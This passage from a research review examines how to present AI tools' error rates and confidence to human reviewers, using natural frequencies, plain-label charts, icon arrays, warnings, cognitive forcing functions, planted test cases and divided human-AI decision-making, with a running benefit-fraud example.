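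Natural frequencies also don't help with every question. In *How general is the natural frequency effect*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked about combinations, such as how likely a woman is to have breast cancer and test positive. For the benefit tool, the equivalent would be the share of all claims that are both fraudulent and flagged, which is 0.9%. They found no general advantage for natural frequencies, and people who read the numbers from a two-by-two table did better with percentages. If the mind were suited to counts, people should have found counts easier here too. The nested-sets account explains the result more easily, because a table of percentages already contains the answer.

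Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested the accounts differently in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*. People's reasoning ability should matter little if the mind handles natural frequencies automatically, and more if people have to analyse how the groups fit together. They found that differences in how people think predicted who solved the problems. Fenwick and colleagues cite another study in which working memory and a habit of checking one's first answer predicted success even with natural frequencies.

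Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their critics often test ordinary frequencies, such as "5 out of 100", rather than natural ones, and that their account always included the way smaller groups fit inside larger ones. Their reply is fair and leaves the two sides closer than the long argument suggests. They still disagree mainly about the claim about evolution, which experiments with word problems can hardly settle.

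An office can use the same sentence to describe its tool whichever account is right. If the nested-sets account is right, a diagram that clearly shows the groups should also work.

### Whether the reader is to blame

Gigerenzer concludes from these experiments that base-rate neglect is partly the fault of whoever chose the format. He compares it to division with Roman numerals, which a person may struggle with despite being able to divide. He also cites a study of 135 children in Beijing, in which most of the sixth-graders solved problems stated in natural frequencies but no child solved any stated in conditional probabilities. He is replying to some economists and legal scholars who cite base-rate neglect as evidence that people are irrational and that governments should steer their choices.

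By this argument, the vendor or office that wrote the data sheet is partly responsible when an overseer misreads it. If a manager reads "sensitivity 90%, false positive rate 5%" and concludes that most flags are right, rewriting the sheet will probably help more than telling the manager about cognitive bias.

Most people in the meta-analysis still failed to solve the problems when given natural frequencies, so the format's benefits can be overstated. Hoffrage and colleagues, for example, write that the old claim that people's mental limits make them bad at such problems "is now known to be incorrect", because it holds only for probabilities.

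"Base-rate neglect" is also a poor description of many wrong answers. The most common wrong method in the Salzburg experiment was to work out how many people both have the disease and test positive, and give that as the answer. For the benefit tool, this means multiplying 1% by 90% and concluding that 0.9% of flags are right. Someone who does this has used the base rate but forgotten to compare the result with all the flags, so reminding them that fraud is rare would not correct the mistake.

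### Showing an AI's confidence as counts

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested whether counts also help people use an AI's confidence scores. Fifty people without medical training judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin showed cancer. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing its answers.

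The researchers divided participants into four groups. One saw no confidence score, one saw the AI's raw score as a percentage, and one saw a calibrated percentage, such as 72%. The fourth saw the calibrated score as counts. For a score of 72%, these participants read that the AI would classify 72 of 100 similar cases as benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

| What participants saw | Did they switch more often when the AI was more confident? | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one |
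|---|---|---|
| No confidence score | No | 8 of 18 cases |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated counts | Yes | 12 of 21 |

Only participants who saw counts followed the AI more when it was more confident. They were also less prone to false reassurance when they and the AI agreed on a wrong answer. Their confidence then fell by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the confidence of participants who saw no score rose by about 13 points.

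Even so, people who saw counts switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as everyone else. Following the AI's confidence helps only if that confidence is low when the AI is wrong, and sometimes it wasn't. The AI classified one cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer. Participants who saw counts also didn't feel that they understood the scores any better. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with income predictions, showing confidence as a count out of ten changed when people relied on the AI but not how often they were right.

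The counts in Cao and colleagues' experiment are also odd. If the AI is 72% sure that a case is benign, one would expect about 72 of 100 such cases to be benign, but a participant could easily read the display as meaning 51 of 100. At 90% confidence, the same method would give about 81 of 100. A drop in confidence from 90% to 72% thus looks like a drop from 81 to 51, which makes an unsure AI seem much less sure. Participants may have responded to this exaggeration rather than to the use of counts.

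The experiment had only about a dozen people in each group, too few to be conclusive. Its display also didn't show how common cancer was, so the experiment didn't test whether natural frequencies help people judge flags. An office would have to test the sentence "90 of the 585 claims we flag are fraudulent" with caseworkers to find out whether it improves their decisions.

### When counts fail or mislead

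One reason people fail at problems given in natural frequencies is that they convert the counts back into probabilities, which makes the calculation harder. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants did this and then failed at the calculation. They suggest that people stick to the method they know, and school has taught most people to expect percentages. People might be less likely to convert the counts if they are given the total number of flags, so that only one division remains.

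People who are bad with numbers may benefit least. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high on numeracy. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study, however, six doctors who complained that they couldn't do mathematics did as well as their colleagues once they had natural frequencies. Six doctors are weak evidence against a study of 342 students, and doctors who say they are hopeless at mathematics may still be better at it than many people.

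Natural frequencies also mislead when the base rate behind them is wrong or out of date. Suppose the benefit office's data sheet says that 90 of 585 flagged claims are fraudulent, and fraud then falls by half while the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Of 10,000 claims, 50 are now fraudulent, and the tool flags 45 of them along with about 498 honest ones. Only about 8% of flags are now right, but the sheet's counts still give 15%. A sheet that gave only the sensitivity and false positive rate would still be correct. An office that uses counts should therefore date them and update them when the base rate changes.

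Many offices don't know their base rate. If staff investigate only flagged claims, they can't tell how many frauds the tool missed or how common fraud is. "Of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent" sounds as though somebody counted them, even if the 100 is a guess. Checking a random sample of all claims would give a better estimate.

The group also has to be large enough for the counts to be whole numbers. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer show how a counsellor could explain an HIV test to a man at low risk. Of 10,000 such men, one has the virus and will almost certainly test positive, and one of the others will also test positive. A man who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 2 chance of having the virus. In a group of 1,000, each of those counts would be a tenth of a person. When a researcher visited 20 German health centres as a client, none of the counsellors explained the risk in natural frequencies.

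Finally, counts can make a risk feel larger than percentages do. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that psychologists and psychiatrists rated a patient as more dangerous when they read how many similar patients would become violent than when they read the equivalent percentage. An approver may likewise worry more about "495 honest people flagged" than about "a false positive rate of 5%", and more about "10 frauds missed" than about "a sensitivity of 90%". A vendor could use this to play down its errors, without stating anything false, by giving them as percentages and its successes as counts.

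## Diagrams, plain labels and analogies

Engineers usually show a tool's hits and errors in a four-cell table, with cells named "true positive", "false positive" and so on. Shen and colleagues studied why lay people struggle with this table and then tested replacements, using data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

### What makes the four-cell table hard to read

Researchers interviewed seven people from non-technical fields and surveyed 102 online workers. Both groups answered questions about the standard table and then described what they had found difficult.

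All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. One interviewee knew "positive" from medical tests but couldn't tell whether here it meant that the tool had labelled someone high risk or that the person had reoffended.

Many people also had trouble with the layout. In the survey, 54% lost track of which way to read the table and mixed up the two kinds of error. With the benefit tool, this would mean confusing the 495 false alarms with the 10 missed frauds. Mistaking a total for a single cell was another common problem, reported by 45%. Someone who did this with the benefit tool would say that all 585 flagged claims were fraudulent, when only 90 were. About 10% found it hard to compare quantities, especially between two groups of defendants.

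Everyone in the survey saw the technical terms, so the layout may have seemed harder than it is. Some participants blamed the table's designer, and one thought the designer "should be fired". Others felt stupid. An approver who feels stupid may not ask the vendor what a number means.

### Plain labels and flow charts

Shen and colleagues then designed four replacements. The simplest kept the table but described each cell in plain words, such as "labelled high risk but did not reoffend". The other three used the same words in charts, each meant to solve one of the layout problems. A tree diagram separated the layers, a flow chart used arrows to show the reading direction, and a bar chart showed the quantities.

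In the experiment, 483 online workers who had never heard of a confusion matrix each saw one of the five designs. They answered 11 questions, with a bonus for right answers, and rated how easy the design was to understand.

| Design | Questions right, out of 11 | Rated ease, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
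| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels helped people answer about one and a half more questions correctly and made the table seem much easier. Of the three charts, only the flow chart helped people do significantly better than the table with plain labels. That result is uncertain because the difference would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three charts at once.

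The flow chart divides cases first by the tool's label and then by what really happened. For the benefit tool, it would show 10,000 claims splitting into 585 flagged and 9,415 passed, and the 585 splitting into 90 fraudulent and 495 honest. A reader who wants to know how often flags are right would find the 90 and the 495 side by side.

People who saw the flow chart got the most questions right but gave it the lowest ease rating of the four new designs, though the differences among those four ratings could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues think the charts were less familiar than a table. An office that chose the design its staff rated easiest could therefore miss the one they read most accurately.

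The question that matters most to a reviewer is what share of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. Only one of the experiment's 11 questions asked this, while four concerned the false positive rate, and Shen and colleagues don't report results for it separately. On the group of four questions that includes it, plain labels raised the average score only from 2.63 to 2.86, which could be chance, and the flow chart raised it to 3.16. More than half of the gain from plain labels came from simpler questions that asked people to find a number in the table.

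### Bar charts for choosing a threshold

In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman tested Classee, a bar chart they had designed for people who choose or adjust a system. For the benefit tool, it would have one bar for fraudulent claims and one for honest claims, both crossing a horizontal line. Flagged claims would appear above the line, with the 90 caught frauds next to the 495 false alarms. The 10 missed frauds and the 9,405 honest claims that the tool passed would appear below it.

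Of the eighteen participants, six worked in machine learning, six worked in mathematics or had a mathematical background, and six had neither kind of expertise. Each used the bar chart, a table of counts, or a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at each threshold.

The technical terms caused problems for participants at every level of expertise. Twelve of the 18 had difficulty with them, including some machine-learning practitioners, and ten had trouble telling which way an error went. All but one of those who used the tables confused false positives with false negatives. One practitioner said, "Clients only ask for accuracy," but could not recall its formula.

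Participants also had trouble applying the terms to a real decision. They first had to find the threshold with the most false positives or false negatives. Then they had to choose a threshold for a use such as detecting cancer cells, where they had to avoid missing any. The second task used the same data but took much more effort, because participants had to work out what a "false negative" would be in a cancer test, a step that plain labels make unnecessary.

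People without expertise gave more wrong answers than the others, and those who used the table were also overconfident. Those who used the bar chart had confidence that better matched whether they were right. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues say their results don't generalise, since only two people at each level of expertise used each display.

Bar charts helped little in Shen and colleagues' larger experiment, but the labels there were already plain. A chart may help more when the terms are confusing.

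Classee would also be hard to read when the condition being detected is rare. If the bar for honest claims were 10 centimetres long, the bar for fraudulent claims would be about a millimetre. Rescaling the bars would make the fraudulent claims visible, but it could hide how rare they are.

### Trees, tables and icons for base-rate problems

These charts show readers the finished counts for each outcome. Psychologists have mostly tested diagrams on a harder task, in which people use the base rate and the error rates to work out how often a positive result is correct.

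Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, gave 111 medical students four such problems about medical tests. Each student saw each problem in a different version, either as text or as a tree diagram, with either percentages or natural frequencies.

| Share of answers that were right | Text | Tree diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 6% | 22% |
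| Natural frequencies | 42% | 60% |

The tree diagram helped with both percentages and natural frequencies, but using natural frequencies instead of percentages helped more than adding the tree. Students who answered correctly took a median of just under three minutes with a tree of counts and almost ten minutes with percentages in text, though the second figure comes from only about seven students.

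For the benefit tool, a tree of this kind would start with 10,000 claims and split them into 100 fraudulent and 9,900 honest, then split each group into flagged and passed. The reader has to collect the 90 flagged fraudulent claims and the 495 flagged honest ones from different branches. A double tree adds a second tree that splits the claims by the tool's labels first, so both numbers also appear together. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023), a review of this research, reports that double trees did better than single ones in one study, but that nobody had repeated the comparison.

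A diagram filled with percentages may not help. Hoffrage and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that trees and two-by-two tables improve performance when they contain natural frequencies but not when they contain probabilities. One study of this question, *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015), tested 259 school students aged 16 to 18. The medical students' rise from 6% to 22% goes against that conclusion, perhaps because they were more used to percentages than the school students.

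Icon arrays are grids with one small picture for each person or case. An office could show its 585 flagged claims as icons and colour 90 of them. According to Cui and colleagues, people did better with icon arrays than with no picture, overlapping circles or a divided square. In one study, even most of the children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers, solved at least half of the problems with icon arrays. Hoffrage and colleagues describe an experiment in which a similar grid helped patients more than natural frequencies in text alone.

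Other experiments found no benefit from pictures. Cui and colleagues describe one by Khan and others in which only 20% of participants solved the mammography problem and pictures did not significantly improve their answers. Although 89% of participants said they had used the pictures, some found them confusing and relied on the text, and others doubted that the pictures were credible. Other studies found that making the icons more lifelike didn't help, and that success depended more on how well people already read graphs. People who are good with numbers tend to count the icons, while people who are bad with numbers usually don't.

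A diagram can also change which mistake people make. *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations* (Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel, 2020) examines the wrong methods people still use when given both natural frequencies and a diagram. An office that gives caseworkers the finished count, 90 of 585, could still use a diagram to explain why that count is so low.

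### Comparing an AI's accuracy to a weather forecast

Analogies, like Amsterdam's simplified ratings, are meant to make a number easier to grasp, but they do so by comparing it with something familiar. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested such analogies with 281 online workers who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then decided again after seeing an AI's advice.

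One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The third read that figure with a comparison to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The analogies seem to have made the final decisions slightly worse. People who saw an analogy were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither.

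All three groups would have done much better by copying the AI, which was right on seven of the ten applications. In a pilot study, 20 people who worked without the AI were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, as half the applications deserved approval.

The main evidence that analogies made the figure easier to grasp is weak. Participants who knew the thing used for comparison well rated their understanding of the AI higher than those who didn't, but the analogy group as a whole didn't rate its understanding significantly higher than the other groups did. He and colleagues also did not test understanding objectively.

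Some comparisons caused problems of their own. Many participants knew nothing about French trains. One who distrusted weather forecasts wrote, "so I thought the same of the system", although five-day forecasts are right about 75% of the time.

In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three comparisons. They were far more familiar with the forecast and the vaccine than with the trains, but followed the AI about equally often with each. Everyone saw analogies in this experiment, so it can't show whether an analogy was better than none.

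He and colleagues think people followed the AI too little because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans. This is a guess, because the study did not measure how well participants thought they were doing, but Yin and colleagues' dating experiment supports it. People in that experiment followed the model more after seeing their own score beside the model's. He and colleagues also suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could be wrong, which made relying on it feel riskier than relying on themselves. That might explain the lower accuracy, but the analogy group did not report less trust in the AI or follow it significantly less.

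### Understanding a number and acting on it

Someone can understand "75% accurate" perfectly well and still override the AI, because they believe that their own judgment is better.

Researchers therefore need to test understanding and action separately. Shen et al. and Binder et al. tested whether people could answer questions about the numbers, but didn't ask them to use an AI's advice. He et al. recorded what people did with the advice, but used only ratings to measure how well they understood the number.

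A researcher could combine the two by asking loan officers, before recording their decisions, how many of 100 new applications the AI would get right and how many they would get right themselves. An officer who answers "75" and "85" has understood the AI's figure but may overestimate their own accuracy, which a better diagram won't correct. An officer who thinks the AI would get only 40 right has misread the figure or doesn't believe it, and might benefit from a clearer display or better evidence.

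*Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (2025) had people estimate health risks and choose a treatment. Icon arrays worked well for both tasks. Placing two charts side by side without showing the difference between them made estimates less accurate and led people with lower literacy to choose the wrong treatment more often. An approver comparing two fraud tools may have the same difficulty, so a chart could state the difference directly, for example "Tool B catches 5 more frauds and wrongly flags 300 more honest people".

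### Colouring the doubtful phrases

A language model's answer can mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't show a reader which ones may be false. Designers can instead colour each phrase by how likely it is to be accurate. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this on 208 IBM employees.

Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors, and a source text that they were told to treat as correct. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants saw the answer unmarked, then in six marked versions. These coloured the whole answer, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores, either phrase by phrase or in smaller units such as single words. Participants rated their trust in the AI and how easy it was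 to check the answer, and ranked the designs by preference.

Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase. With it, trust in the AI rose from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. The rating for ease of checking rose from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment, but the rise from 4.81 to 5.03 in the second could be chance. Numerical scores on single words made checking seem harder in the second experiment, where the rating fell to 3.57.

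Do and colleagues did not measure whether people found more errors. Participants also saw the unmarked answer first every time, so they already knew the text when they rated the coloured versions. The researchers chose the colours knowing where the errors were, whereas a real system would sometimes colour a true phrase red and a false one green.

They suggest that colouring helps people trust an AI the right amount, because participants who had thought the answer inaccurate then trusted it more, and those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. But people who give unusually low or high ratings tend to give more moderate ones the next time, even if nothing has changed. It is also unclear why people should trust an AI more after learning that half of its answer is wrong, unless they are rating the colouring instead.

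Studies of how people judge the answers found both benefits and harms. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting the facts from the question that support an answer. This helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but tended to make them believe wrong ones. People seem to become more sceptical when doubt is marked and more accepting when support is marked, whether or not the answer is right.

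Readers may also disagree about what a label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about chatbot answers labelled with confidence scores such as "85%". Some thought the score was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. If a developer has tested the scores, a plainer label would be "About 85 of 100 answers with this score were right".

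## Warnings, practice and changes to the reviewing task

Clearer labels and charts don't help if a caseworker never opens the file, so an office can also try to change how people review. It can warn them that the AI makes mistakes, let them practise on cases with known answers, hold back the AI's advice until they have thought about the case, or let the AI decide some cases alone.

### Warning people about AI errors

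*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones. They first practised with feedback. Then they classified 60 samples with an AI's verdict, "positive" or "negative", above each picture. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, always on the same kind of sample, for example those with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. Finally, they classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its mistake.

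| Experiment | What participants read | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Errors on similar samples later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
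| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the same accuracy, "20% wrong" and "80% correct". The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group significantly outperformed only the group that read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. Vicente and Matute nonetheless conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. Two earlier studies of the same wordings reached different conclusions about whether the choice matters.

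Misjudging the AI's accuracy was not why students followed its wrong advice. The AI's true error rate was about 17%. Of the three groups, the one that had read nothing about accuracy gave the closest estimate, 22%, but followed the wrong advice most often. Students who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%.

In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. They made clearly fewer errors than the other half. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI. This time, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People with the AI got about a third of the samples in question wrong, whether or not they had read the warning, while people who never had the AI got 4% wrong.

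Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after they switched the AI off. Unwarned people then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning reduced errors.

These participants also had little to gain from the AI. Over all 60 samples in the third experiment, people were wrong about 3% of the time without the AI and about 6% with it, while the AI alone was wrong 17% of the time. A warning that made people ignore the AI completely would have reduced their errors. When a tool is better than its reviewers, the same warning could make them reject good advice, as happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence scores were too high or too low.

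A warning about hallucinations had a small but more selective effect. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six a blatant one. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, for example, the true answer was white, the subtle falsehood pale violet and the blatant one neon green. About half the participants saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the answers might contain inaccurate information.

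| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without making people more suspicious of true ones. But warned people still rated subtle falsehoods slightly above the middle of the scale, and they were about as willing to share answers as people who saw no warning. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were false. In an office where most answers are true, staff who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

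### Checking more without choosing better

A warning can also change how people check without improving what they decide. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. In each of two tasks, they chose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

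One group read that similar systems make errors and was told to check all the relevant information before deciding. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. But their choices weren't significantly better. They picked 4.39 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second.

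The control group already chose well, so there was little room for improvement. Some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. In the second task, the warned group checked significantly more only on pages that showed the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where none of the planted errors were visible. Something similar happened to the programmers who tested a coding agent's work for a plausible problem but missed the real one. A warning that named the likely errors, such as unrecognised foreign degrees, might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

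The warned group rated its own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 versus 3.72. Some of that difference reflects the extra checking, because two of the four questions were about how thoroughly participants had checked. Still, a manager relying on such ratings could conclude that the warning had improved staff's decisions.

Two other measures failed. The first reminded participants that European data protection law made them responsible for checking the dashboard's assessment, and told them they would have to explain their reasoning. They felt more responsible, but they checked no more than the control group and made no better choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments may already expect someone to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome.

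The second replaced an overall matching percentage with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds, compared with 106 in the first task), but they did no more checking elsewhere and made no better choices. The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends giving people less aggregated data to improve their decisions.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

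Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Examples from medicine include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about the ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

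| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing measures more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. With these measures, participants followed its wrong suggestion 48% of the time, down from 64%. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

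They also did no better overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals should have raised the total by almost five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people got about 67% right under the forcing measures, compared with about 72% when they saw its advice immediately. The forcing measures therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

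The experiment found no significant difference between the three measures, but they take different amounts of staff time. A 30-second wait on each of the benefit tool's 585 flags would take almost five hours. Giving an independent answer takes as long as judging the case. Clicking a button takes almost no time, but a caseworker with a long queue may simply click it for every case.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that chose a design by staff satisfaction could pick the one that lets the most errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing designs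 to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

The benefit may depend on who is reviewing. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient.

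### Keeping the two judgments separate

Another drawback of asking people for a first answer is that they tend to keep it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people who worked with and without AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and theirs was wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when theirs was right and the AI's was wrong.

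The researchers propose never showing the reviewer the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average but by only 0.2 points in one of them.

The method worked because the second person had no earlier answer to defend. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. But where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people often find the same cases difficult. The method still did better overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. An office that mainly wants reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes would do better with ordinary advice.

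In effect, two people and an AI take a majority vote. Berger and colleagues give a formula for its accuracy when the two people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent. If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the AI, the vote beats the AI alone only when

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2 > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

For people who are right 70% of the time, the left side is (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4. They can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time, but they would worsen the results of a more accurate one. The real limit will be lower if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In one data set on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the office would do better to use the AI alone.

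The method needs a second person for about 20% to 49% of cases, and the first person has to judge every case without help. That may be practical for scans that a doctor reads anyway, but it probably isn't for 10,000 benefit claims that a tool screens so that staff don't have to. The researchers calculated these results by pairing answers that people had already given. In a real office, a second reviewer who knew that a colleague and the AI had disagreed might decide differently.

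### Practice with feedback

Offices could also let reviewers practise on old cases and then show them the right answers. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people checked a system more carefully after encountering its errors. The programmers reviewing a coding agent fixed more defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed.

Feedback doesn't always help, however. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after each of 30 statements. They got faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they remained overconfident. One possible reason is that each result concerned a single statement. Participants would have had to keep their own tally to see how often they were wrong when they overruled the AI.

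What people practise also matters. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, everyone had to show that they could classify the samples before starting, and those who worked without the AI made few errors. Yet many of those who had its advice accepted its wrong verdicts on the same samples. They had practised the task without AI advice, so they had no practice at contradicting it. Staff may learn more from cases that include some of the tool's real mistakes, as long as they also include its correct answers. Vicente and Matute point to research in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less, and warn that this can lead people to use it too little.

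### Planted test cases

An office can mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work to measure whether they catch errors. The recruitment and tissue experiments both used planted errors to measure this.

Asking reviewers about the AI's mistakes is no substitute for testing them with planted errors. In the third tissue experiment, more than 80% of those who worked with the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and their average estimates of its error rate were 19% to 20%, close to the true 17%. A manager who interviewed them would probably have thought they were supervising it well, and only the planted errors showed that they accepted about a third of its wrong verdicts.

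The planted cases should include both right and wrong advice. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. An office also needs a fair number of planted cases, because someone who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could easily have a long-run rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Small samples are therefore better for judging a team or a procedure than for ranking individuals.

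Airport security already uses planted cases in live work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners report them. An organisation can therefore test reviewers without stopping their work, but the method transfers only partly to reviewing AI. A screener looks for an object that is visible in the image, whereas a caseworker may have to phone the claimant or an employer to find out whether a flag is wrong, which is impossible if the claim was invented for the test. Old claims with confirmed outcomes would be more realistic, but staff might recognise them.

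An office can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so reviewers could catch all of those and still miss a new kind. Since the recruitment and tissue experiments used planted errors only to measure people's performance, they can't show whether regular testing makes reviewers more careful.

### Letting the AI decide some cases

An office could let the AI decide the cases where it is reliably confident and send people the rest, instead of trying to improve every review. Agarwal and colleagues used their first fact-checking experiment to predict how well this division of work would perform, then tested it on about 2,000 new participants.

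| Who decides | Accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the work was therefore more accurate than leaving it all to either side, and it took less than half as much of people's time as having them decide everything. (The times in the table count statements that the AI decided as zero.)

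Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining statements made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. When people judged every statement, they did as well when shown one of only three estimates (24%, 57% or 81%) as when shown the exact figure. An office may therefore lose little by replacing precise scores with a few levels, as long as the meaning of each level has been tested.

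In the first of the two divided designs, the AI decided a statement when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, the ranges where people had done worse than the AI. To find such cut-offs, an office has to know how often the AI is right at each score and how often its own staff are right on the same cases. If the AI's "75%" answers are right only 60% of the time, the office will automate cases that people would have judged better.

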